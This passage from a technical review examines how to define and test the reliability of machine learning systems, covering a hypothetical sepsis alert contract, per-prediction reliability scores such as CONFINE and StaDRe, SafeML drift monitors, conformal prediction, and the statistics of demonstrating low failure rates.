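|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 99.9 per cent (assumed) | Reliable by most standards |
| Response time | Under one second (assumed) | Reliable |
| Sensitivity, the share of sepsis patients who get an alert | 33 per cent | Unreliable |
| Alert burden | 18 alerts per 100 admissions | Depends on how many the staff can check |

Whether a model counts as reliable depends on who chooses the indicator. The hospital's computer department may care most about uptime, the doctors about sensitivity, and the nurses about the alerts they have to answer. Kowalewski (2021) describes an approach from telecommunications in which reliability is the operator's ability to provide a service with the parameters its customers expect. Under this approach, the hospital would choose the indicator, as the customer, rather than the supplier. But patients have the most to lose from a missed case,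 and they may not know the model exists.

A company can also choose a poor indicator. In *A Key Performance Indicator Quality Model and Its Industrial Evaluation*, Staron, Meding and colleagues set out to develop a way to judge the quality of performance indicators, since software companies rely on them for decisions such as whether to release a product. A company should at least choose its indicators before it sees the results. If it can decide afterwards which indicator was vital, it can call almost any product reliable.

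The hospital needs a limit on both sensitivity and alert burden, because the two conflict. If it sets the model to raise alerts at a lower level of risk, the model will find more cases but also raise more false alarms. If the hospital considered sensitivity alone, a useless model that raised an alert for every patient would get a perfect score.

Sensitivity also gives every missed case the same weight. A missing alert may make no difference if a doctor has already recognised the sepsis and started treatment, but the patient may die if nobody has noticed. The 2004 taxonomy considers severity when defining the failures that a dependable system must avoid, but a single indicator like sensitivity does not reflect it unless the hospital counts dangerous misses separately.

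Overall accuracy can also hide failures that cluster in one group of patients. Kandikatla and Radeljić report that image models trained mostly on light-skinned patients performed worse on lesions on darker skin, which led to missed diagnoses.

The choice of indicator also affects when the model counts as having failed. Suppose an epidemic fills the imaginary hospital with patients who have fevers and fast pulses but not sepsis. Alerts double, the staff start ignoring them, and three weeks later the hospital switches the model off. Judged by uptime, the model was reliable until it went offline, but judged by alert burden, it had failed weeks earlier. In the taxonomy, the switch-off is a shutdown, and the failure happened when the alerts stopped being useful. This account is more sensible, but the hospital can date the failure only if it decided beforehand how many alerts were too many.

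### The case for a qualitative definition

The definition is more useful at the start of a project, before anyone has failure data. A hospital choosing its first sepsis model can't estimate how long the model will run without failing on its own patients. But it can decide that missed cases are worse than false alarms and that false alarms are worse than a slow screen. With that ranking, it can reject a product whose supplier reports only uptime.

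Qualitative evaluation is a recognised way to assess dependability, so the word "qualitative" is not a mistake in itself. The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues includes both qualitative and probabilistic evaluation in fault forecasting. In qualitative, or ordinal, evaluation, engineers identify, classify and rank the ways a system could fail. In probabilistic evaluation, they estimate how far the system has attributes such as reliability and availability.

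Ranking predictions by reliability can also be enough for some decisions. Bosnić and Kononenko's 2010 paper is about scores that usually separate more reliable predictions from less reliable ones without giving the size of the error. A doctor with time to double-check ten of a hundred predictions could use such scores to choose which ten.

A hospital can't determine from a ranking of models whether any of them is good enough. A model that misses 60 per cent of sepsis cases ranks above one that misses 67 per cent, but the hospital might reasonably refuse both. Naming a vital performance indicator is a good first step in writing a reliability requirement, but it isn't a complete definition of reliability.

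### Definitions in standards and guidelines

The International Electrotechnical Commission's list of dependability terms (IEC, 2017) offers some help in separating the properties that the definition combines. It puts measures of availability and reliability under different headings, whereas Bosnić and Kononenko's examples, as Akram and colleagues report them, include availability as a type of reliability. The IEC's arrangement is better because availability and reliability can differ as widely as they did for the drug pump.

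Lewis and colleagues define reliability as the capability of a machine learning component to "perform specified functions without failure under normal operation." They place accuracy under a separate attribute, functional correctness, and response time under another, time behaviour. This makes it easier to describe what is wrong with a component, since a slow model and an inaccurate one need different repairs. They define robustness separately, as the ability to preserve functional correctness under specified fault modes or conditions.

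This definition of reliability still leaves gaps. It doesn't mention a time period, and "without failure" allows no failures. If the specified function is to detect every case of sepsis, probably no model is reliable. Developers can avoid this by specifying a function that allows some mistakes, but then they have to specify how many. "Normal operation" is also vague, since a hospital and its supplier could disagree about whether an epidemic is normal.

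The 22 practitioners in the survey rated reliability among the five most important attributes, along with testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness. But more than half were unfamiliar with quality attributes or had only read about them. When they listed in their own words what they test or should test, they mentioned availability only once. So although these practitioners value reliability, they may not all mean the same thing by it.

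Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Lewis and colleagues collected 163 attributes for their list from three international standards and two earlier studies, and found different names for the same attribute. They sorted the attributes into 80 groups and judged that developers could test 44 on the component itself. They criticise ISO/IEC 25059, the international standard on the quality of AI systems, for combining attributes of components with attributes of whole systems. For example, a supplier who sells only the sepsis model can measure its sensitivity on past records, but can't test how quickly nurses will respond to an alert.

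In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue for developers and assessors, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) divide reliability into five risk areas: reliability in standard cases, robustness, the interception of errors in the model, uncertainty, and the control of dynamics. The assessment of each area includes a risk analysis and criteria for meeting the objectives. They point out that suitable criteria depend heavily on the application, so a system that analyses job applications needs different ones from a system that inspects car bodies. This is a fair defence of general definitions without a threshold. No single limit could suit both systems, but a standard could require each developer to state a limit.

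Broad policy frameworks are even less specific. According to Kandikatla and Radeljić, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists reliability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, which also include validity, safety and security. They describe Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act as rules for high-risk systems, including rules on risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. Developers can't test a model for reliability if it is only named as a desirable characteristic. Kandikatla and Radeljić's own framework is more practical on this point because it recommends that teams define measurable performance indicators and alert thresholds when they first set the system's objectives.

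The next table compares the main definitions by what a tester would need to know.

| Definition | Function | When service has failed | Operating conditions | Period | Tolerated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity of correct service | Implied by "correct" | When service stops being correct | Not stated | Implied by "continuity" | Left to the definition of dependability |
| Vital performance indicator | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
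| General meaning reported by Bosnić | The system's functions | Not stated | Ordinary and adverse | Not stated | Not stated |
| Telecommunications, as described by Kowalewski | A specific service | Implied by the parameters customers expect | Specific operating conditions | Not stated | Not stated |
| Machine learning component, by Lewis and colleagues | Specified functions | When a specified function fails | Normal operation | Not stated | None allowed |

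None of these definitions provides everything a tester needs. The 2004 phrase, "continuity of correct service", is the best starting point because it includes a failure event and implies a duration. The vital performance indicator adds a measure for deciding whether service was correct. The people who write the requirement have to supply the rest.

### Writing a usable requirement

Suppose a hospital's contract says that "the sepsis alert system must be reliable." The supplier could satisfy this just by keeping the software online. To make the requirement testable, the hospital has to specify six things.

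| Element | What the hospital might specify |
|---|---|
| Function | Warn ward staff about adult patients who are developing sepsis, before a doctor has ordered treatment |
| Indicators | The share of sepsis patients for whom staff receive such a warning, and the number of alerts per 100 admissions |
| Thresholds | At least 80 per cent, and no more than 15 alerts |
| Operating conditions | All adult wards of this hospital, including during epidemics, with patients' measurements entered within an hour |
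| Period | Each calendar month for one year after launch |
| Tolerated frequency | No more than one month in the year that breaks either threshold |

The contract could then read: "For one year after launch, on all adult wards, and provided that staff enter patients' measurements within an hour, the system must warn staff about at least 80 per cent of patients who develop sepsis before a doctor orders treatment. It must raise no more than 15 alerts per 100 admissions. Performance will be assessed each calendar month, including during epidemics, and the system may miss one or both limits in at most one month."

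The numbers are illustrations, and the hospital's doctors and nurses would need to set the real ones. A system with the figures reported for the Epic model would break both limits every month. The hospital doesn't need a separate limit on uptime, because patients who develop sepsis while the software is offline get no warning, which lowers the measured sensitivity. An outage that affects no such patient would not count against the supplier.

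The operating conditions determine who is responsible when something changes. If the contract excluded epidemics, the supplier would have no obligation during the weeks when the wards were busiest. The hospital can't reasonably blame the supplier for missed cases if its own staff enter measurements six hours late. The hospital could also set the same sensitivity threshold for particular groups of patients, provided each group has enough cases to measure.

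The tolerated frequency of bad months must allow for chance, because even a good model will have some. Suppose the model's true sensitivity is 85 per cent, above the limit of 80 per cent, and 70 patients develop sepsis each month. If the misses are independent, the measured sensitivity will fall below the limit in about 9 per cent of months. If the hospital tolerates only one such month a year, it will have about a 31 per cent chance of rejecting a model that meets the limit. Tolerating two would reduce this to about 10 per cent, but would also make it easier for a poor model to pass.

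This requirement doesn't account for severity, since a month with 79 per cent sensitivity and a month with 10 per cent each count as one bad month. The hospital could add a stricter requirement for the worst failures, for example that sensitivity must not fall below 50 per cent in any month. Railway engineers similarly assign functions to integrity levels according to how dangerous a failure would be.

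## Reliability scores for single predictions

A hospital that checks its sepsis alerts every month learns how good they were on average. That average is the same for every patient, but a doctor deciding whether to act on one alert needs to know whether that particular prediction is likely to be right. Some machine learning researchers use "reliability" to mean trust in a single prediction. Bosnić and Kononenko, whose survey is the source of the definition in terms of a vital performance indicator, trace the idea to statistics, where people attach confidence intervals to their estimates.

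A reliability score is a number that indicates how far people can trust a single prediction. A program has to compute the score before anyone knows the right answer, so it can't measure the error directly. It can use only the model, the new input and the training examples, whose answers are known.

### Computing a score without the answer

Some scores work for only one type of model because they use its internal mathematics. Bosnić and Kononenko wanted scores for any regression model, which is a model that predicts a quantity such as a price. *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions* (Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues, 2013) gives the formulas. Suppose a model predicts that a patient's cancer will return after K = 10 months.

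Sensitivity analysis shows how easily one extra example can move the prediction. A program adds the patient to the training data with a slightly false answer, K + δ, trains the model again and records its new prediction for her, K₊. It then does the same with K − δ to get K₋. For one value of δ, the two scores are

- SAvar = K₊ − K₋
- SAbias = [(K₊ − K) + (K₋ − K)] / 2

and the full versions average these over several values. If a false answer of 11 months moves the prediction to 10.6 and a false answer of 9 months moves it to 9.2, SAvar is 1.4 and SAbias is −0.1. The high SAvar suggests that few other examples are holding the prediction in place.

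The bagging score is the variance of the predictions from 50 versions of the model, each trained on a random sample of the training data drawn with replacement. If these predictions range from 4 to 20 months, the prediction depends heavily on which patients were in the sample.

Other scores use the patient's nearest neighbours, the training examples most similar to her. In local cross-validation, the program leaves out one neighbour at a time, trains a model on the rest, and averages the errors on the neighbours it left out. A simpler score, CNK, is the neighbours' average known answer minus the prediction, K. If the five most similar patients had a recurrence after 30 months on average, CNK is 20 and the prediction of 10 months looks doubtful. The density score depends only on how many training examples lie near the new input, not on their answers.

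Bosnić and Kononenko used SAbias and CNK in signed and absolute versions. They also combined the bagging score with CNK into a score called BVCK, bringing the total to nine scores.

### How well the scores follow the error

They tested the nine scores on 28 datasets with 8 types of regression model, which gave 224 experiments per score. In each experiment they left out every example in turn, predicted its value, computed the score and compared the score with the actual error. A score succeeded if it had a statistically significant positive correlation with the error.

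The best single score, BVCK, succeeded in 54 per cent of experiments. Success rates varied greatly between datasets. On a dataset about computer processors, 81 per cent of the combinations of score and model succeeded, but 1 per cent did on a dataset about brain size, which had only 20 examples.

Bosnić and Kononenko therefore looked for a way to choose a score automatically. In their more successful method, a program divides the known examples into subsets, measures how well each score correlates with the error in each subset, and picks the score with the highest average correlation. The chosen score correlated significantly with the error in 73 per cent of experiments, and none of the correlations was significantly negative. A quicker method, which chooses a score based on seven traits of the dataset and model, reached 57 per cent.

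The 73 per cent figure covers only 15 of the datasets, because the calculation was too slow to run on all 28. It is therefore not quite comparable with the figures of 54 and 57 per cent, which cover all 28. The 15 were probably no easier than the full set, because the single scores succeeded on about 37 per cent of attempts there and 40 per cent on all 28, judging by the published results for each dataset.

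With 200 examples, a correlation of 0.14 is significant but accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the errors, so the result does not mean that the scores catch 73 per cent of bad predictions. In a trial with 1,035 breast cancer patients, only BVCK correlated significantly with the error in predicted recurrence time, and both selection methods chose it.

The scores are also not probabilities. Each has its own scale, on which a larger number means a larger expected error. A CNK of 20 does not mean a 20 per cent chance of error, so a clinic can't use such a score to accept only predictions that are 95 per cent likely to be right.

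### CONFINE

None of these scores uses the errors that the finished model made on similar cases. Briesemeister, Rahnenführer and Kohlbacher (2012), in *No Longer Confidential*, proposed one that does, called CONFINE:

CONFINE(x) = 1 − (1/m) Σ εᵢ²

Here m is the number of nearest neighbours and εᵢ is the model's error on neighbour i. If the errors on three neighbours are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, their mean square is 0.03 and the score is 0.97. A higher score means more trust, the reverse of Bosnić and Kononenko's scale. The score can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, and it depends on the units. Converting the same data from centimetres to millimetres changes the errors to 1, 2 and 2 and lowers the score to −2.

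Briesemeister and colleagues therefore turned the score into an interval. Their program sets the two ends using the spread of errors on training examples with similar scores. A doctor would see "between 6 and 15 months" instead of 0.97. These intervals are approximate, and on small datasets they contained the right answer less often than they should have.

The test of CONFINE measured whether wider intervals went with larger errors, on a scale where 1 is the best possible result. With linear regression, the average score was 0.27 for predictions of how strongly protein fragments bind to immune molecules and 0.08 for predictions of the activity of chemical compounds. A wide interval can correctly contain a small error, so these low scores don't necessarily mean the intervals are poor. Even a weak relationship was useful on the immune data, where the predictions with the narrowest intervals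 had a mean squared error 39 per cent lower than the whole set, compared with only 9 per cent lower on the chemical data.

CONFINE's scores can be misleadingly high when the data shift. Every input has nearest neighbours, however distant, so an image from an unfamiliar scanner can get a high score because the model did well on images that barely resemble it.

### StaDRe and the series of zeros

Akram and colleagues tried to correct this for time series such as share prices. Their reliability score, StaDRe, adds a term for how far the new data lie from similar training data:

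StaDRe(X*) = [2 − (1/m) Σ εᵢ² − f(c, X*) / f(c, O)] / 2

- X* is the new stretch of data.
- c is the cluster of training stretches that X* most resembles. The clustering method allows for stretching in time, so a slow rise can match a fast one.
- (1/m) Σ εᵢ² is the mean squared error from CONFINE, with m members of the cluster as the neighbours.
- f(c, X*) is the distance between the cluster and the new stretch. Akram and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, as in their robustness test.
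- O is a series of zeros, and f(c, O) is the cluster's distance from it.

The score is the average of 1 minus the mean squared error and 1 minus the ratio of the distances. Each term is 1 at best.

Dividing by f(c, O) is meant to put the shift in proportion, but zero is an arbitrary reference point. Akram and colleagues scaled their prices from −1 to 1, so zero is presumably the middle of the price range, and there is no reason for a forecast to be less reliable there. Suppose the mean squared error is 0.02 and the new stretch lies 0.05 from its cluster.

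| Cluster's distance from the zero series | Ratio of the distances | StaDRe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.02 | 2.5 | −0.26 |

The score falls from nearly perfect to below zero, even though the past errors and the size of the shift are the same in every row. The formula also divides by zero for a cluster of zeros. A better reference would be the typical distance between members of the cluster, which stays the same if someone adds a constant to all the prices.

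The score can also vary between runs on the same data, because Akram and colleagues set m to the size of the smallest cluster and drew that many neighbours at random from any larger one.

Their experiment used the share prices of five companies, with 80 per cent of each series for training and the rest for validation. They computed StaDRe at random points in the validation data, plotted it against the forecast error and fitted a curve, which showed smaller errors at higher scores. They concluded that this validated the measure. But a curve fitted to many points can show this trend even if the score is badly wrong for the few clusters near zero.

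### Checking the robustness test

The robustness test, StaDRo, uses only a limit on the distance from the training data, so the zero series does not affect it. With an error limit of 500 for Google, the eight stretches that passed had errors of up to 284, and the three that failed had errors of 620 or more.

The test's 24 correct verdicts almost certainly come from the same stretches of data used to fit the curves. The validation data, a fifth of each series, has room for 11 full 70-day stretches for Google and 13 for JP Morgan, not counting the days the model needs before its first forecast. The results table has the same numbers of rows, and Akram and colleagues mention no separate test set. The table therefore shows that the curves match the data they were fitted to, which is much easier than predicting new data.

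The perfect score also depends on the error limit. These are some of the JP Morgan results, in order of distance.

| Days of validation data | Distance from training data | Distance divided by limit | Error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 491 to 560 | 46.6 | 0.48 | 4.1 |
| 421 to 490 | 66.7 | 0.68 | 7.2 |
| 631 to 700 | 76.6 | 0.78 | 5.1 |
| 351 to 420 | 78.9 | 0.81 | 3.3 |
| 701 to 770 | 105.0 | 1.08 | 10.4 |
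| 841 to 910 | 114.8 | 1.18 | 14.8 |

With an error limit of 8.5, any distance limit between 79 and 105 correctly separates the good forecasts from the bad every time. With an error limit of 5, no distance limit works, because one strict enough to reject days 421 to 490 would also reject days 351 to 420, when the forecasts were good. For Google, the error rises with distance at every step, so this problem does not arise.

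### SafeML

StaDRe and StaDRo extend SafeML, a family of monitors that compare a model's inputs in use with its training data. *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes the procedure. During training, a program stores curves like those used for the Wasserstein distance, one for each feature and class. In use, it collects enough inputs, sorts them by predicted class and draws the same kind of curves. If the old and new curves are close enough, the operators can trust the model's decisions, and if not, a person may have to intervene. The user has to decide what counts as close enough, which *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes as a challenge. The German specification DIN SPEC 92005 cites SafeML.

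*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to single photographs of traffic signs. For each of the three colour channels, its program measures the Wasserstein distance between the photograph and the training images of the predicted sign. It then draws many random samples and calculates a p-value, the share of samples that lie at least as far from the training images as the photograph does. It flags the photograph if any of the three p-values is 0.01 or less.

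The monitor flagged eight of ten published examples, including two that the classifier had read correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider these false alarms acceptable and acknowledge that the monitor also misses some wrong predictions. They concentrated on photographs that the classifier had misread, so the results don't show how often the monitor would flag a correctly read sign. That could happen often, because one photograph has a much narrower range of colours than thousands of training images combined.

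A p-value can guarantee only a limit on false alarms. If new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, a valid test at 0.01 will raise a false alarm about once in a hundred times per channel. The p-value does not guarantee that the model is accurate, because the inputs' distance from the training data and the model's accuracy can change independently. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that tests on single features can detect a shift that does not harm the model's performance. For example, if a hospital admitted more patients from an age group the model predicts well, the test would raise a warning even though the model's overall accuracy had improved.

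The opposite case, in which accuracy falls but the distance from the training data does not rise, is more dangerous. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which the labels become randomly corrupted but the inputs keep the same distribution, so the distance stays at zero. Something similar would happen if a hospital changed its definition of sepsis, since the patients' measurements would look the same but some of the correct labels would change.

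*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) therefore aims for a monitor that reacts only to harmful shifts. One signal in this line of work is disagreement among several models, which is similar to Bosnić and Kononenko's bagging score. This signal should cause fewer pointless alarms, but models trained on the old definition of sepsis would all give the same outdated answer.

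### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a stronger guarantee than any of these scores. It produces a range or set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. In the simplest version for forecasts, someone takes 99 past cases that the model was not trained on and computes the size of the error in each. If the 90th smallest error is 4 dollars, every new forecast gets a range of plus or minus 4 dollars.

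This works because the old and new cases are assumed to be exchangeable, which means that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. The argument holds even for a poor model, although the ranges will be wider.

The 90 per cent is an average over all cases. If a fifth of a camera's images are dark, the ranges could contain the right answer for 98 per cent of the other images and only 58 per cent of the dark ones and still meet the guarantee. The simplest version gives every prediction a range of the same width, so it doesn't help a doctor choose which predictions to check. Developers can use a reliability score to vary the width. They divide each past error by its score before sorting, then multiply the resulting width by the new case's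 score. The guarantee still holds, provided the score is positive and does not depend on the past cases' errors.

When exchangeability fails, prediction ranges can contain far fewer outcomes than their stated percentage. The JP Morgan share price forecasts had a typical error of about 2.6 over the first 420 days and about 12.1 over the last 210. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, 90 per cent ranges based on the early period would contain only about 27 per cent of the late prices.

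Losing the guarantee does not always lead to such bad results. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) uses a conformal method to decide which machine-made labels people can accept without checking. With the error limit set at 5 per cent, 5.00 per cent of the accepted labels on ordinary ImageNet photographs were wrong. On artificially brightened photographs, the error rate stayed fairly steady, but the method accepted fewer labels. The paper offers no theoretical guarantee for that case, so a user would have to test each new type of shift.

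### Estimating accuracy after a shift

Operators may care less about a single prediction than about whether the model is still accurate enough to use. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) separates this question from the aim of conformal prediction, whose ranges don't directly measure how well the model performs.

The simplest estimate of a classifier's accuracy is its average confidence. If it gives its chosen answers an average probability of 90 per cent, perhaps 90 per cent of them are right. But neural networks tend to be overconfident. One remedy is to use labelled validation data to find the confidence threshold where the share of predictions above it equals the measured accuracy. The estimated accuracy on new data is then the share of new predictions above that threshold.

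A single threshold works badly when some classes are rare, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Li and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each class. Across three image classification tasks and 197 kinds of shift, this reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 4.38 to 3.50 percentage points. With a step that first adjusts the probabilities, the error fell from 4.45 to 2.93 points.

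An estimate with an average error of three points is accurate enough for many purposes, but the error is much larger in some cases. When Li and colleagues tested a model only on its two rarest classes, the estimates were off by an average of 21.7 points, even with separate settings for each class. Sensitivity was also harder to estimate than accuracy, with an average error of about 15 points. A hospital that requires its sepsis system to find 80 per cent of cases could not rely on an estimate that might easily be 15 points off. The error also depends on the estimation method. *ALSA* (2025) compares several methods on ImageNetV2, a newer collection of photographs for the same task, and their average errors range from 0.75 to 9.57 points.

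These methods share a limitation that better calibration can't remove. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that they commonly assume the inputs have changed but the relation between inputs and right answers, P(Y | X), has not. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states that without any assumption about the shift, meaningful prediction of the new labels is not feasible. Suppose the sepsis model is right 95 per cent of the time under the old definition of sepsis and 70 per cent under the new one. The inputs and the model's outputs are identical in both cases, so any estimate of its accuracy made without labels must also be identical, and will be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

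| Method | What it judges | Guarantee | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of Bosnić and Kononenko | One prediction | None | The score does not follow the error on that dataset |
| CONFINE | One prediction | None | The nearest training examples are not really similar |
| StaDRe | A stretch of data | None | The cluster lies close to the zero series |
| SafeML | A batch of inputs or one image | At most, a limit on false alarms | The right answers change but the inputs do not |
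| Conformal prediction | One prediction | The range contains the right answer at a chosen average rate | Old and new cases are not exchangeable |
| Accuracy estimates | A batch of predictions | None without an assumption about the shift | The relation between inputs and answers changes |

### Warnings and failure rates

A score can help a system maintain correct service because it is available before anyone knows the correct answer. For example, a car's detector might process ten frames a second and fail after ten misses in a row. If its score dropped at the first miss, the rest of the car would have 0.9 seconds' warning. A warning that comes too late to prevent a failure can still turn an unsignalled failure into a signalled one, so that users know not to rely on the prediction.

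But a reliability score does not show how often the model fails. Briesemeister and colleagues normalise their scores by ranking each prediction against the training predictions. About half of the training predictions therefore rank in the lower half, whether the model is wrong 1% or 10% of the time.

The number of warnings doesn't show how many predictions are wrong. Suppose two hospitals each make 1,000 predictions and get 50 warnings. At the first, half of the predictions with warnings are wrong, along with 2 per cent of the other 950, which makes 44 failures. At the second, a tenth of the predictions with warnings are wrong and all the other predictions are right, which makes 5 failures. To find out which situation it is in, each hospital has to check a sample of its predictions against the right answers, including some that came without a warning.

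## Estimating the probability of failure

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system will handle a request incorrectly when the request is drawn at random from its operational profile, the inputs it receives in use. A hospital can estimate this probability by checking a random sample of its model's predictions, but the estimate applies only to patients like those in the sample. If the inputs change, the probability can rise even though the model stays the same.

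Imagine a camera that reads road signs in three kinds of weather.

| Weather | Share of demands | Probability of failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Rain | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Snow | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00050 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.00068 |

Snow accounts for 1 per cent of the demands and nearly three-quarters of the failures. Suppose the manufacturer starts selling the camera further north, and four percentage points of the demand profile move from clear weather to snow. The shares become 0.86, 0.09 and 0.05, and the probability of failure roughly quadruples, to about 0.0027. A team that measured all three failure probabilities perfectly but assumed 1 per cent snow when the true share was 5 per cent would underestimate the probability of failure by the same factor.

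### Dividing the input space into cells

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, turn this sum into a general method for classifiers. The project, led from the University of Liverpool, estimates the probability λ that a model misclassifies a random input:

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

Opᵢ is the share of the operational profile that falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability of a misclassification within that cell. The method was demonstrated on a challenge that Siemens Mobility set, in which each input is a point in a square. The labels could stand for red and green traffic lights.

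The first step is to divide the square into cells so small that every point in a cell should have the same right answer. The cell size depends on the smallest distance between points with different labels, which was estimated at 0.004013. Cells 0.004 wide gave a grid of 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.

The next step estimates the profile by kernel density estimation. A program replaces each recorded input with a small smooth hill and adds up the hills. The height of the surface at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives Opᵢ. This step needs no labels, so a company can use raw recordings from operation.

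To estimate λᵢ, the program draws random points within the cell and counts how many the model gets wrong. If the cell contains labelled data, the program uses their label as the correct answer. If the labels conflict, it sets λᵢ to 1 as a conservative choice. If the cell is empty, it uses the majority vote of the model's own predictions there. It then multiplies each λᵢ by its cell's weight, adds the products to estimate λ, and combines the uncertainties of the estimates into an upper bound on λ.

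Dong and colleagues applied the method to the Siemens data and to two other artificial datasets, one sparse and one dense.

| Dataset | Error on the test set | Average over cells, all weighted equally | Estimate of λ | Test error divided by λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% | 3.7 |
| Sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% | 9.7 |
| Dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% | 1.5 |

On the Siemens data, λ is higher than the plain average because the model makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs are most common.

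The gap between λ and the test error is harder to accept. If the test points come from the operational profile, the share that the model gets wrong is already an unbiased estimate of λ, so the two should roughly agree. The gap more likely comes from the vote in the empty cells than from the models' robustness, which is Dong and colleagues' explanation. Where the model is wrong throughout an empty cell, its wrong answer wins the vote and is treated as correct, so the program records no failures. The gap is widest for the sparse data, which presumably leave more cells empty, and narrowest for the dense data.

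The upper bounds also look too tight. For the Siemens data, the 97.5 per cent bound is 0.4899 per cent, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 per cent. With the published variance of 0.000004, the paper's formula gives a bound of about 0.88 per cent. The published bound is correct only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation, not the variance.

### From points to photographs

The space of photographs is too large to divide in this way. Dong and colleagues' underwater robot takes pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. If each value runs from 0 to 1 and the cells are 0.06 wide, the number of cells has about 240,000 digits. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second neural network to compress each picture into eight numbers and estimate the profile in that smaller space. They then test the model on a random sample of small regions around real pictures and weight the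 results by the profile.

The underwater robot, tested in a simulated tank, has to follow a route, inspect equipment and dock by itself. Its detector recognises six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. A second case study used a real wheeled robot that detects five kinds of traffic sign. Both studies compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which adds pictures slightly altered to mislead the model.

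Adversarial training lowered the estimated λ for the underwater robot. On the wheeled robot, it reduced mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the model less reliable overall. On CIFAR-10, the collection of low-resolution photographs, adversarial training also lowered the estimated λ but nearly doubled the test error, from 8.5 to 16.3 per cent. A buyer who cared about accuracy on ordinary photographs would reasonably prefer the model with the higher estimated λ.

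They list seven assumptions behind these estimates.

| Assumption | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different right answers keep a minimum distance apart, and the data show what it is | New data may contain a closer pair |
| The dataset represents the operational profile | Developers usually collect similar numbers of examples of each class, however rare the class is in use |
| A cell smaller than the minimum distance has one right answer | Some cells may still straddle a boundary |
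| In every cell, the model does better than guessing | The vote hides regions where the model is badly wrong |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Real variations, such as changes in lighting, may favour one part of it |
| The estimates for the cells are independent | The stated uncertainty may be too small |
| For photographs, most of the uncertainty comes from sampling the regions | The estimate leaves out errors in the profile itself |

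Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about the operational profile may not hold in practice. They suggest giving more weight to the kinds of input that experts expect to be common, using records from similar products, or updating the profile with data from the running system. They doubt that any other method achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. They knew of only two earlier studies that had used the operational profile to test learned components.

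### How many tests without a failure

Testers can avoid cells altogether by drawing n demands at random from the operational profile and checking every output. If the probability of failure is p and the demands are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true probability is below p, they need this chance to be at most 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

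Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives

n ≥ ln(20) / p ≈ 3/p

Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands therefore requires about 30,000 demands without a failure. The same formula works for a failure rate per hour, so supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

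As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 95 per cent confidence here means that a system worse than the claim would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. This is different from a 95 per cent probability that the tested system satisfies the claim.

A system can also satisfy the claim and still fail the test. The road-sign camera's failure probability of 0.00068 is below one in 1,000, but the camera has only a 13 per cent chance of handling the 3,000 demands needed to show this without failing. A camera that failed once in 10,000 demands would pass about three times in four. One failure during the test doesn't rule out the claim, but it raises the number of demands required from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

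Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for a learned component. At ten frames a second, a camera records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes on a dry motorway, but these provide far fewer than 30,000 separate tests because a detector's results for neighbouring frames are correlated. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), doubts about independence eventually undermine the confidence gained from a run without failures, however long the run. Confidence can keep growing if there are a few isolated failures, presumably because they are evidence that failures do not cluster.

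### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

A requirement of one failure in a billion hours is less excessive than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that if just one critical system failed at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

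Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the testing time for a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until its first failure would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years. They doubted that anyone could afford to test more than ten copies of such an expensive system.

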